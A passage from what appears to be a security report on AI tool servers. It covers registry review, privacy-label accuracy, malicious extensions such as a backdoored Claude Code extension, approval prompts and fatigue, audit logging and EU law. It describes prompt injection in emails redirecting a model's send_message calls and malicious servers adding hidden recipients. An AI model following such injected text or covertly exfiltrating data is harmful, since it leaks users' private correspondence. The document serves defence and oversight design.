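Of the three, OpenAI had the rule on changes closest to the fingerprint check a host could make. Once the directory listed an app, OpenAI locked the names, descriptions and signatures of its tools. A publisher who wanted `send_message` to accept a `bcc` field had to resubmit the app. Like a fingerprint, the lock covered the definitions but not the code behind them.

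The official registry's policy leaves more thorough moderation to subregistries such as GitHub's MCP Registry, which copy its data and apply their own rules. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has more experience with the Visual Studio Marketplace, its store for extensions to the code editor VS Code. According to OffSeq's *Eclipse Foundation Mandates Pre-Publish Security Checks for Open VSX Extensions*, Microsoft scans those extensions for malware and rescans them periodically.

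### How accurate privacy labels are

A directory could show the mailbox server's disclosure record on its listing page, much as an app store shows an app's privacy label. The server's publisher would write the record, just as app developers write their own labels, and researchers have measured how often developers get those labels wrong.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, tested 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store. They put invented personal details on their test phones, opened each app without interacting with it, and searched its network traffic for those details and for known tracking addresses. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their privacy labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, because the test would have missed apps that collect data only after the user logs in or presses a button.

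Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues studied 1,759 iPhone apps for *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Not all of these labels were false, because an app can contain a library without using it and Apple's rules exempt some data collection from the label. But users who chose an app because it was labelled as collecting no data would often have been misled.

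Google's labels were no more accurate. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues had a program operate almost 5,000 Android apps and compared the traffic with each app's Data safety section. They found that 81% of the apps misrepresented what they collected or shared. A program that presses buttons triggers more data collection than one that only opens the app, as Koch's did, so the gap between 81% and Koch's 16% doesn't show that Android developers are less honest.

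Many of the errors probably arose because developers didn't know what data their apps collected. Third-party libraries were the most common source of undeclared data in the Android study, and a developer who adds an advertising library may not know what it sends. To address this, Apple has required many widely used libraries since May 2024 to include a privacy manifest, a file that describes the data they collect. Developers now have better information for their labels, but the library's maker writes the manifest and the label still depends on that unverified statement.

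#### GPT Actions

ChatGPT had third-party tools before it supported MCP. A GPT is a customised version of ChatGPT, and an Action lets it call an outside service, much like a tool on a remote server. Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied about 2,600 Actions in *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*. They used a language model to identify the data each Action requested in its specification, then compared that with its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. Some requested passwords, which OpenAI prohibited.

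OpenAI already required a privacy policy for any public GPT with an Action, but that rule had achieved little. The requirements it introduced for apps in December 2025 are more specific about what a policy must cover. A reviewer would still have to compare the policy with the tool's inputs, as Jaff and colleagues did. Their method measures the data an Action requests and can't show what its operator keeps.

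They also found that Actions used together in one GPT could be exposed to up to 9.5 times more data than each would receive alone. The same can happen with tool servers. If a user asks the assistant to find a letter about a biopsy, the words "biopsy results" may go to the mailbox server, and a calendar server may receive them too if the assistant then schedules an appointment. No publisher can list in advance everything a model will send. A label for a tool server should therefore describe what the publisher does with any text its server receives, such as how long it keeps search words and who else gets them.

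#### A mostly accurate label on a malicious extension

In August 2026 the company Manifold Security reported 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's public extension store for VS Code-compatible editors. Each copied the name of a real extension and only collected data. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) reports that 58 sent little more than the computer's name. The other 19 also sent details of the user's project and of the systems that build and test its code.

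Those 19 had disclosed most of this in a "Telemetry" section of their listings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*. The section also promised that the extension took no source code or passwords. Manifold checked these statements against the code and found them true, with one exception. The listing claimed that the extension sent only the names of certain settings, but the code also sent their values, which could include the full name of a private repository.

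A reviewer who checked three or four of the claims would probably have found them all correct. The extensions also show that an accurate label is not evidence of good intent, because someone planning a later attack could use data that the user had, in a sense, agreed to send.

### The record of extension stores

Browser and editor extensions resemble tool servers more closely than phone apps do. Small teams or single developers write many extensions, and an extension can read private material from other services, such as the pages a user visits.

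*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examined several years of records and found that extensions containing malware had stayed in Google's store for an average of 380 days. Half of the extensions with publicly known vulnerabilities were still available and vulnerable two years after disclosure. *Detection of Inconsistencies in Privacy Practices of Browser Extensions* (Bui, Tang and Shin, 2023) used a program to compare extensions' data collection with their privacy statements. The program found contradictions in 820 of about 47,200 Chrome extensions, or less than 2%, and roughly 85% of its findings were correct. This rate is far lower than the rates for phone apps, but the program could only detect data transfers that it managed to trigger.

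Google has since phased out the older extension format, which allowed an extension to download and run code after the review. The current format requires the package to contain all the code an extension runs. A directory of remote tool servers can't adopt this rule, because a remote server's code runs where the reviewer can't see it.

Open VSX has had more trouble than Chrome's store, and its operator has added new controls after each wave. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency to a fake extension for the Solidity programming language. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake ranked fourth in the store's search results and the real extension eighth, probably because the fake had a more recent update. After the store removed it, another fake appeared under a name that looked like the real developer's, with a capital "I"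 in place of the "l" in "Blanco".

Attackers then began using real publishers' accounts. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates Open VSX, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed some publishing tokens in public repositories. It promised shorter-lived tokens and an automatic check of each release, according to heise's *Open VSX*. Three months later, someone with access to a real developer's account released malicious versions of four established extensions, which together had over 22,000 downloads. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Supply Chain Attack Used Compromised Dev Account to Spread GlassWorm* (2026) quotes a researcher who could still download three of the malicious versions on 2 February, three days after their release.

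The operator's next step was to check extensions before publishing them. Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes a system to detect impersonation, exposed passwords and known malicious patterns, and to hold suspicious uploads for review. According to OffSeq, enforcement was planned to start in March 2026. If the operator kept to that plan, the system had been running for about four months when the 77 counterfeits arrived. They copied the names and publisher names of real extensions, the kind of impersonation the checks were supposed to catch. The store removed them by 3 August, about a week after the first upload. Malicious Chrome extensions, by comparison, had lasted over a year on average, although Manifold's report may have shortened the delay on Open VSX.

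Serious harm can happen within a week. In May 2026, an attacker used a malicious VS Code extension on one employee's device to copy GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *github internal repositories breached*.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026 an attacker used Cursor's extension marketplace to distribute a malicious version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Cursor is a code editor built on VS Code, and CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* identifies its owner as SpaceX. For about 11 hours, users who requested certain versions of the extension could receive a copy that tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers.

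Cursor published its own account of the attack on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). By that account, the attack began at Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for other businesses, which exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it. The key could only read one shared storage area. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, that area held records of users' coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of the records contained unredacted credentials.

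With those credentials the attacker reached some of the online services Cursor uses internally. Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. By then the attacker already had a credential that could publish extensions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Finally, according to Cursor, as quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the attacker put the modified copies directly on the cache, the temporary store from which the marketplace serves its files. The copies carried Anthropic's real identifier, `anthropic.claude-code`, and the version numbers 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

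The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the keys allowed to log in to the computer over SSH, a standard method of remote access, and then connected to the attacker's server. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code also sent the names, though not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. On most Windows and Mac computers, the remote login would have failed because turning on SSH requires administrator rights that the extension lacked.

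Cursor withdrew the copies at about 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and took the whole marketplace offline. At Cursor's request, the cloud company hosting the attacker's server shut it down, which cut off the remote connections and the data reports. Cursor then replaced its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and found no other altered extensions. It detected the last malicious activity on 1 November. Cursor's figure of 5,000 affected users is an upper limit that counts people who requested those versions and may have received the malicious build.

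Early reports also blamed Open VSX, where the security company Phorion said it had found the package. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this the next day, and Cursor's later account matches his. Microsoft asked Anthropic and reported that Anthropic's systems were not involved either.

The usual store checks would not have stopped this attack. A review of the extension Anthropic had submitted would have found nothing wrong with it, and "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Sharma told Help Net Security. An editor that compared the file with a hash or signature from Anthropic would have rejected it, unless the attacker could replace those as well. An employer that waited one day before installing new versions would also have avoided this one. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, advises a short review window before installation, with a faster route for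 urgent security fixes.

Remotely disabling the extension would not have stopped all of its malicious code, because it had placed separate scripts on the computer that kept running after the extension was gone. Cursor therefore warned that uninstalling might not be enough and published cleanup scripts.

A directory of remote tool servers stores their addresses, not their code. An attacker who took over the directory's publishing system could replace the mailbox server's address with that of their own server. New users would find the familiar name and badge, sign in to the attacker's server and give it access to their mail.

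### Where the comparison with app stores fails

An app store is powerful largely because users have few other ways to install software. On an iPhone, most people can install apps only from Apple's store, and the operating system limits what each app can do even if the reviewer made a mistake. Many hosts, by contrast, let a user connect a tool server by pasting its address or adding a few lines to a configuration file. If a directory rejects a malicious mailbox server, the server's publisher can still post the address on a forum with setup instructions.

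The official registry doesn't accept servers that only a private network can reach, and advises organisations to list them in their own private registry. An employer therefore has to arrange any review of its internal servers itself, even though they may hold far more sensitive data than anything in a public directory. The employer is also best able to control installation as an app store does, by allowing staff to connect only servers on an approved list.

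A tool server's effect depends partly on the model using it, so a review done with one model may not hold for another. App reviewers have less of this problem because they can expect an app to behave much the same on different phones. A company that makes both the host and the directory knows which models its users have and can repeat its tests when it releases a new model. An independent registry serves many hosts and can't do this for all of them.

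App stores can require a new review before an update reaches users, but a directory can't hold back an update to a remote server.

### The case against gatekeepers

Publishers spend time as well as money on reviews. A volunteer who publishes a free mailbox server would need to prove their identity, write a privacy policy, fill a demo mailbox with realistic messages and answer the reviewer's questions. A large company can assign this work to an employee, but the volunteer would do it in their spare time and repeat it for the next directory, which has its own form. Directories could reduce the work by accepting the same disclosure record and test account, and by asking for less from servers that handle no private data.

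A more serious objection is that the companies running the directories compete with the publishers they judge. Google makes an assistant and runs Gmail, so if it controlled a directory, it would have a reason to delay another company's mail server. OpenAI's guidelines allowed it to remove an app at any time and for any reason, which would give a competitor little basis for contesting a removal. Directories need some discretion, because they can't wait for a hearing when they find malware. But they could remove the server first, then publish the reason and let someone outside the product team decide the appeal. The official registry's appeals are at least public, so outsiders can see how the maintainers treat similar cases.

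The market for VS Code extensions shows how such restrictions can also weaken security. Microsoft's terms limit its marketplace to its own products, so Cursor and other editors built on the same code use Open VSX instead. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, these editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but many of the extensions didn't exist on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered the names and received the installations. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* reports that in July 2026 the company Pluto Security identified 150 names on Open VSX that could lead developers to packages from unrelated accounts. Microsoft may have good reasons not to pay for its competitors' downloads, but the split left two stores with separate rules about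 who owns a name, which attackers exploited.

Critics also argue that a badge makes people careless. Someone who sees "verified" next to a mailbox server may assume that an expert has read its code, when the directory only confirmed a domain name. The privacy label studies support this concern, since a false label in an official store probably looks more credible than the same claim on the developer's website. But removing all badges would hide useful information. A directory could instead write "Publisher's domain confirmed on 3 June; tool definitions read; code not reviewed", which is much harder to misread.

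#### Federated registries

The MCP Registry leaves standards to subregistries in an attempt to avoid a single gatekeeper. It also publishes a common interface for registries, so a host that supports the interface can switch between them. A publisher that one subregistry rejects can still appear in another.

An employer could run a private subregistry for its staff that copies the mailbox server's entry, adds the result of the audit of version 2.3.0, and leaves out every server without an audit. The staff's hosts would then show only the servers on that list. A small charity without a security team could get much of the same benefit by choosing a subregistry whose operator it trusts.

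Federation can leave servers unchecked, because each operator may assume that another is checking them. The official registry leaves scanning to others, and a marketplace might treat a listing there as a sign of quality, although the registry's policy warns against this. A marketplace that relied on npm's scanning could have listed postmark-mcp before npm removed it.

Removals also have to pass through every layer. If the official registry marks the mailbox server as deleted at noon, a marketplace that updates hourly could drop it by one o'clock, but an employer's subregistry that copies the marketplace nightly would still offer it until the next morning. The policy doesn't require the official registry to give a reason, so the employer might not know whether the server contained malware or had stopped working. If the status included the reason and the affected versions, a host could stop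 a malicious server immediately and give users of a broken one time to find another.

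## Approvals and logs while an agent is working

The mailbox server's disclosure record can describe `send_message` as a tool that sends mail from the user's account, but it can't list the messages the model will send. The model writes each call as it works, partly in response to emails that nobody could review in advance.

While an agent is working, a user or employer can use approval prompts to stop a tool call before it runs, and logs to reconstruct it afterwards.

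### What a prompt shows and when it returns

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the design of approval prompts to each host's developer, and they vary widely. Majeed and colleagues give several examples from open-source assistants. 5ire lets the user allow a tool always, never or once. ChatMCP shows a dialog that stays on the screen until the user allows or cancels the call. NextChat logs the model's request and passes it to the server without asking the user.

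A user who answers "Always" when asked to approve a reply to a plumber also allows messages to strangers on any subject, because the permission covers the tool whatever its arguments are. A host could ask again when the recipient is new, when the hash of the tool's definition has changed, or when the model has just read text from a stranger. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or data access without a new approval.

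A useful approval prompt for `send_message` would show the sending account, every recipient and the whole text. It would wrap long lines so that no text runs off the edge of the window, as it did in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### How developers build approval into their applications

In their July 2026 study, Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub with 46 queries and discarded projects with fewer than ten stars or less than 10 KB of content. They used GPT-5, followed by some manual checks, to identify 1,723 applications that connect to tool servers among the roughly 7,000 remaining projects. They then used GPT-5 mini to check up to 20 relevant files from each application for three forms of human oversight. The model's labels were 98.3% accurate across all the study's questions on 50 applications that the researchers had classified themselves.

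| Mechanism | What counted | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The application normally records at least part of its connections, tool calls or errors | 90.8% |
| Allowed list | The application checks whether the user has enabled the server or tool | 77.2% |
| Blocking approval | The call waits until the user allows or denies it | 37.2% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was logging with an allowed list and no approval step. Another 32.3% had all three mechanisms. A further 20.0% had neither an allowed list nor an approval step, so the model could call any tool on any connected server.

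The logging figure is the least reassuring of these, because an application counted as having logs even if it recorded only connections or errors. Far fewer may keep records that would help after an incident. The 37.2% is also hard to apply to ordinary users, because the study excluded commercial products such as Claude Desktop and gave little-used projects the same weight as popular ones. Only 68.7% of the applications were assistants for end users. The rest were developers' test tools and infrastructure, some of which may have no user to ask.

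### Whether people read the prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. But one interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". People tend to overrate their own diligence, and office staff with less technical knowledge may read fewer requests than these practitioners.

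Usage records suggest that users rarely refuse an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that even a perfectly careful user would approve.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to a summary by the blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests.

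Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual review with the classifier as the default on most of its subscription plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The catch rate also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. The test covered computer commands, which are often harder to judge than an email to a plumber.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans because they contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Hostile text could also change an action after the user has approved the plan. For example, a mailbox user could approve a plan to tell the plumber that Thursday works, and the text could then change the address.

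Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Because all the reports describe problems, they illustrate how approval fails but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

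### Isolation or richer prompts

According to the maintainers' March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while enterprises want the protocol to have more annotations so that their hosts can apply finer rules about when to ask for confirmation.

The fatigue figures support the developers' view. If an agent edits a copy of some code in a container without network access, a mistake can't spread, so a hundred prompts would add little protection. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

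For the mailbox server, however, a sandbox can't distinguish a reply to the plumber from a bank statement sent to a thief, so enterprises have good reason to want approval prompts that depend on the situation. The maintainers mention a rule that would block tools that reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data. Applied literally, it would also block the reply to the plumber, so a prompt would work better there.

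An employer could combine both methods by running the server in a sandbox, allowing searches and reading without a prompt, and having the host ask only about messages to new addresses. Suppose an employee makes 30 requests a day like the one about the plumber, each with three calls. Asking about every call would produce 90 prompts, and asking only about `send_message` would produce 30. If three of the messages go to new addresses, asking only about those would produce three prompts, which the employee might read. This rule would miss an attack that sends data to a familiar address, such as a colleague's hijacked account.

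### One log entry

The NSA recommends logging all tool calls with their exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of the results. It also recommends linking sequences of actions across sessions in the logs and sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring systems. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends that clients log tool usage for auditing, but doesn't specify which fields to record.

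An entry for the reply to the plumber could look like this, with invented values. A gateway here means a program on the employer's network that staff use to reach remote servers.

| Field | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 November 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Host, gateway and server, each by its own clock |
| User | Employee 0412 | Host; the gateway and server if the request carries that employee's own token |
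| Host | Assistant 5.1, with the model's name | Host; the others usually have only the name the client reports |
| Server identity and version | `com.example/mailbox`, 2.3.0 | Host, from the address or package it used; the version of a remote server is the publisher's claim |
| Definition hash | Hash A of the `send_message` definition | Host, or a gateway that read the tool list |
| Arguments | The plumber's address, the subject and the text | Host, gateway and server |
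| Approval | Prompt shown at 09:41:58; allowed once at 09:42:06 | Host only |
| Result hash | Hash of "Message sent" | Host and server; a gateway if it reads responses |
| Trace identifier | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | Host creates it; the gateway and server can copy it |

The approval field records when the message appeared and when the user responded, so that an investigator can tell whether the user had time to read it. A user who approves a 300-word message after one second can't have read it all. If the user had already allowed the tool permanently, the entry should refer to that earlier decision, so that the investigator doesn't assume the user saw this message.

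#### How the trace identifier connects the logs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as a request passes through several programs. An MCP proposal, SEP-414, sets out how to carry its trace identifiers in the `_meta` field of a call. The main key is `traceparent`, whose value has this form:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The leading `00` is the format's version. The next 32 characters identify the whole trace, which here covers everything done for the plumber request, and the 16 after that identify the step that made the call. The final pair indicates whether the sender may have recorded the trace. Developers were already using these keys, and the Model Context Protocol proposal fixes their names because different spellings would break the connection between logs. One trace can now start in a host and follow a call through the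 client, the tool server and any services the server contacts, according to the project's release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The trace identifier became more useful when the July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, which an investigator could have used to group calls. It also helps when one action takes several requests, such as when the mailbox server asks which account to use. The repeated call must have a new request number, but a shared trace identifier links the two requests.

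However, a matching identifier does not prove what happened, because a dishonest server can copy it into a false entry. An honest server may also drop the identifier. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage, so an employer has to store audit entries separately or turn off sampling for them.

### Logs kept by the host, the gateway and the server

| Log | What it covers well | What it misses |
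|---|---|---|
| Host | Prompts, approvals, definitions, and calls to all connected servers | What a server did between a call and its result; calls from other programs |
| Gateway | Calls to remote servers from every host that uses it, in one format | Local servers that communicate through standard input and output; approvals; connections that bypass it |
| Server | Calls from every host, and the server's own requests to the mail provider | What the user asked for; approvals; calls to other servers |

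A gateway can generally rely on the tool name in a request's headers, because servers must reject a request if its headers and body disagree. A publisher can also mark arguments to be copied into headers, but the specification advises against this for personal information, so the gateway would normally have to read the body to record the recipient.

A remote server's log is the hardest to obtain because it stays with the publisher. Under older versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server could send log messages to the client through the protocol. The MCP changelog now lists that feature as deprecated and suggests standard error output for local servers, or OpenTelemetry. The host that launches a local server can capture its error output, but an employer that uses a remote server can get the records only if the publisher agrees to share them. The NSA found that many implementations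 keep no log or record only minimal operational data, so the publisher may have little to share.

The mail provider's records are more useful than any of the three logs for detecting a dishonest mailbox server. In the postmark-mcp case, an employer that compared a host's log with the email service's records of delivered messages would have found the hidden recipient.

### When the log becomes a copy of the mailbox

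A full log of the plumber request contains his message, the reply, and the senders, subjects and opening words of 20 search results. After a year, the log could hold much of the employee's correspondence. Deleting an email from the mailbox would not delete the copy in the log, and the people who wrote to the employee would probably not know about that copy.

Such a log is also useful to attackers, as Cursor's stored coding sessions were.

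OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, marks a tool call's arguments and results as possibly sensitive and makes recording them optional. An employer that installs standard monitoring and keeps the defaults may learn that someone used `send_message` at 09:42, but not who received the message. These defaults protect privacy but omit the exact parameters that the NSA recommends recording.

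The NSA's list is already a partial compromise, since it includes exact parameters but only hashes of results. For the mailbox server, a log that followed the list would omit the text of incoming mail but contain every outgoing message in full.

#### Hashing and redaction

Hashing the outgoing text as well would remove that copy. If someone produces the message in a dispute, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. But the comparison would fail if a mail program had changed the line breaks.

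A plain hash gives an email address very little protection. Anyone who obtains the log can hash millions of known addresses on a laptop and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this. The host calculates

t = HMAC-SHA-256(k, address)

where HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash function with a secret key k. The same address always gives the same t as long as the key stays the same, so an investigator can see that 40 messages went to one unknown recipient. Only someone with the key can test which address it was, which means the employer has to store the key away from the log.

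Redaction removes selected values, such as passwords and card numbers, before the host writes the log entry. It works well for values with a recognisable format but is unreliable for private details in ordinary sentences, such as a mention of an illness, because no pattern matches every possible wording. Redaction can also destroy evidence if the removed text included the instruction that misled the model.

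#### Retention and access

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content separately and keep only a reference in the trace. The employer with the mailbox server could keep the basic entries for a year and the encrypted messages for 30 days. Security staff could read the entries at any time, but opening a message would require a second person's approval and create its own log entry. Without such a rule, a manager could use the audit log to read an employee's mail.

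Any limit on how long logs are kept will sometimes lead to the loss of evidence that someone later needs. If a malicious server went unnoticed for as long as the average malicious Chrome extension, the messages from its first months would have been deleted by the time anyone found it. The basic entries would last longer, and they take up little space. For most employers, this is probably better than keeping every message for years in case of an attack.

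### What a log can prove after an incident

Suppose a stranger receives a message meant for the plumber. The host's log and the mail provider's records together can narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Host's log | Mail provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong address and the user approved it | The stranger's address, with an approval | The same address |
| Hostile text from another server changed the address | The stranger's address, perhaps with an approval | The same address |
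| The mailbox server added a hidden recipient | Only the plumber's address | Both addresses |
| Someone else used the server's mail credential | No matching call | A message that the host never requested |

The first two causes leave the same traces in these records. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the full text of the definitions and results that the model read before it made the call, not just their hashes. Even then, the investigator can't be certain that the model acted because of that text, though rerunning the model with the same context might make that explanation more or less likely.

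An approval in the log proves that someone clicked a button, but it is weak evidence that they agreed to the details, because people rarely refuse. Before blaming an employee for approving a wrong address, an employer should check what the prompt displayed and how many other prompts the employee had answered that day.

A log also may not show whether an action happened once or twice. If the connection breaks before a result arrives, the client has to repeat the call as a new request. The host's log then contains two `send_message` calls and one result, and only records from the server or the mail provider can show whether the plumber received two emails.

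Whoever keeps a log may alter it, including an attacker who controls the user's computer. A host can make later changes detectable by linking the entries:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here ‖ means that the host joins the previous hash to the new entry before hashing them. If the host sends the latest hash to a separate system every hour, changing an older entry will produce a mismatch. The entry should contain the keyed hash of a message rather than the message itself, so that the employer can delete the text after 30 days without breaking the chain. A call that the host never recorded won't appear in the chain, but it might appear in the mail provider's records.

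## Laws and official guidance that bear on disclosure

An employer that wants a remote server's log or a promise of security fixes can write either into its contract with the publisher. Free servers usually come without a negotiable contract, so an employer using one depends on what the law requires of the publisher and on official advice about what the employer should check itself.

A law binds everyone who falls within its definitions. Advice from a security agency is binding only if a law or contract adopts it, and a contract term, such as a directory's submission rule, applies only to the parties who agreed to it. None of the main EU or US laws on software, AI or personal data mentions tool servers, so which servers they cover depends on their general definitions.

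### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. A local mailbox server fits that description, but the act applies to it only if someone supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

A free server can still be commercial. Signs include charging more than cost for support, using the server to earn money from another service, and requiring users to provide personal data for unrelated purposes. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, who develops the product or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A distributor that sells someone else's mailbox server under its own name takes on the manufacturer's duties.

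#### Remote servers

The act covers remote processing when the manufacturer is responsible for the software that does it and the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. For example, if a company sells a desktop mail program with an assistant feature that works only through the company's remote server, that server counts as part of the product.

If the company only offers an address for users to paste into another company's assistant, the server may not be part of any of the company's own products. The act excludes cloud services developed outside the responsibility of a product's manufacturer. A separate EU directive on network security covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers, but it deals mainly with how they protect their systems.

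A remote server is therefore more likely than a local one to fall outside the act, even though outsiders can check much less of it. The act requires the European Commission to publish guidance on remote processing, which could settle some of these cases.

#### What manufacturers must disclose

The European Union's act requires manufacturers to give users their contact details, a place to report vulnerabilities, the product's purpose and the date when support ends. Manufacturers must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. For the mailbox server, these arguably include emails from strangers that contain instructions for the model.

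This would require commercial publishers to provide much of the maintenance statement. The act has no similar rule for the text that a server adds to the model's context, so a publisher could comply without disclosing its tool definitions.

Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, the packages that the product uses directly. Authorities can request it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. The server that Corelight tracked had 69 packages, and a top-level list might include only a few of them.

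Support must normally last at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. A commercial mailbox server released in January 2028 would usually need security fixes until January 2033. If the company later releases a substantially changed version, it can limit fixes to that version, provided existing users can switch at no extra cost.

The act treats some updates as substantial modifications, which can trigger a new assessment. One of its examples is a new input element that the manufacturer has to validate. Adding a `bcc` field to `send_message` could qualify if it raised the security risk in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in the original assessment. Rewriting the tool's description could be just as risky, but how the act would treat a change to text written for a model is less clear.

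Most manufacturers can assess their own products, so a CE marking on the mailbox server would usually mean that the publisher itself had checked the server and declared that it meets the rules. Authorities can demand the supporting documents. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Reporting attacks

Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt from most of it unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover older products too. A manufacturer must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

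| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users. An incident counts as severe if, for example, it leads to malicious code running on a user's systems, as happened with the tampered Claude Code extension. The flaw in the archived Puppeteer server wouldn't trigger the reporting duty unless attackers exploited it.

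These rules depend on an honest manufacturer. In the postmark-mcp case the publisher was the attacker, and would hardly have reported itself.

#### Open-source software

Free and open-source software that its manufacturer doesn't monetise falls outside the commercial rules of the European Union's act. Regular releases or financial support from companies don't change this by themselves. People who contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties under the act, and hosting software in a public repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor.

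The act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so a lone volunteer can't qualify. Stewards need a documented security policy, must cooperate with authorities and have some reporting duties, but they can't be fined under the act. The foundation behind MCP could qualify as a steward for the libraries it supports.

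A company that builds a volunteer's server into its own product must take reasonable care that the server doesn't weaken the product's security. If the company finds a vulnerability in the server, it must tell the volunteer and share any fix it has written. But an employer that only installs the server for its own staff isn't supplying a product, so there may be no one with duties under the act in that case.

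### The AI Act and data protection

The EU AI Act's strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants. An assistant that arranges a plumber's visit wouldn't normally be high-risk, but it could become so if an employer used it with the mailbox server to sort emailed job applications. The employer might then take on the duties of the system's provider.

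Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. For a mailbox server, this could include its tool definitions, known flaws and access to its records. The rule exempts suppliers who make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence.

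The provider must also design the system to log relevant events automatically, and must give the organisations that use it instructions covering its limits and its logs. The provider and these organisations must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer that deletes message contents after 30 days would therefore need to check whether the required logs include those contents.

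These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A product that meets the requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

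#### When a server receives personal data

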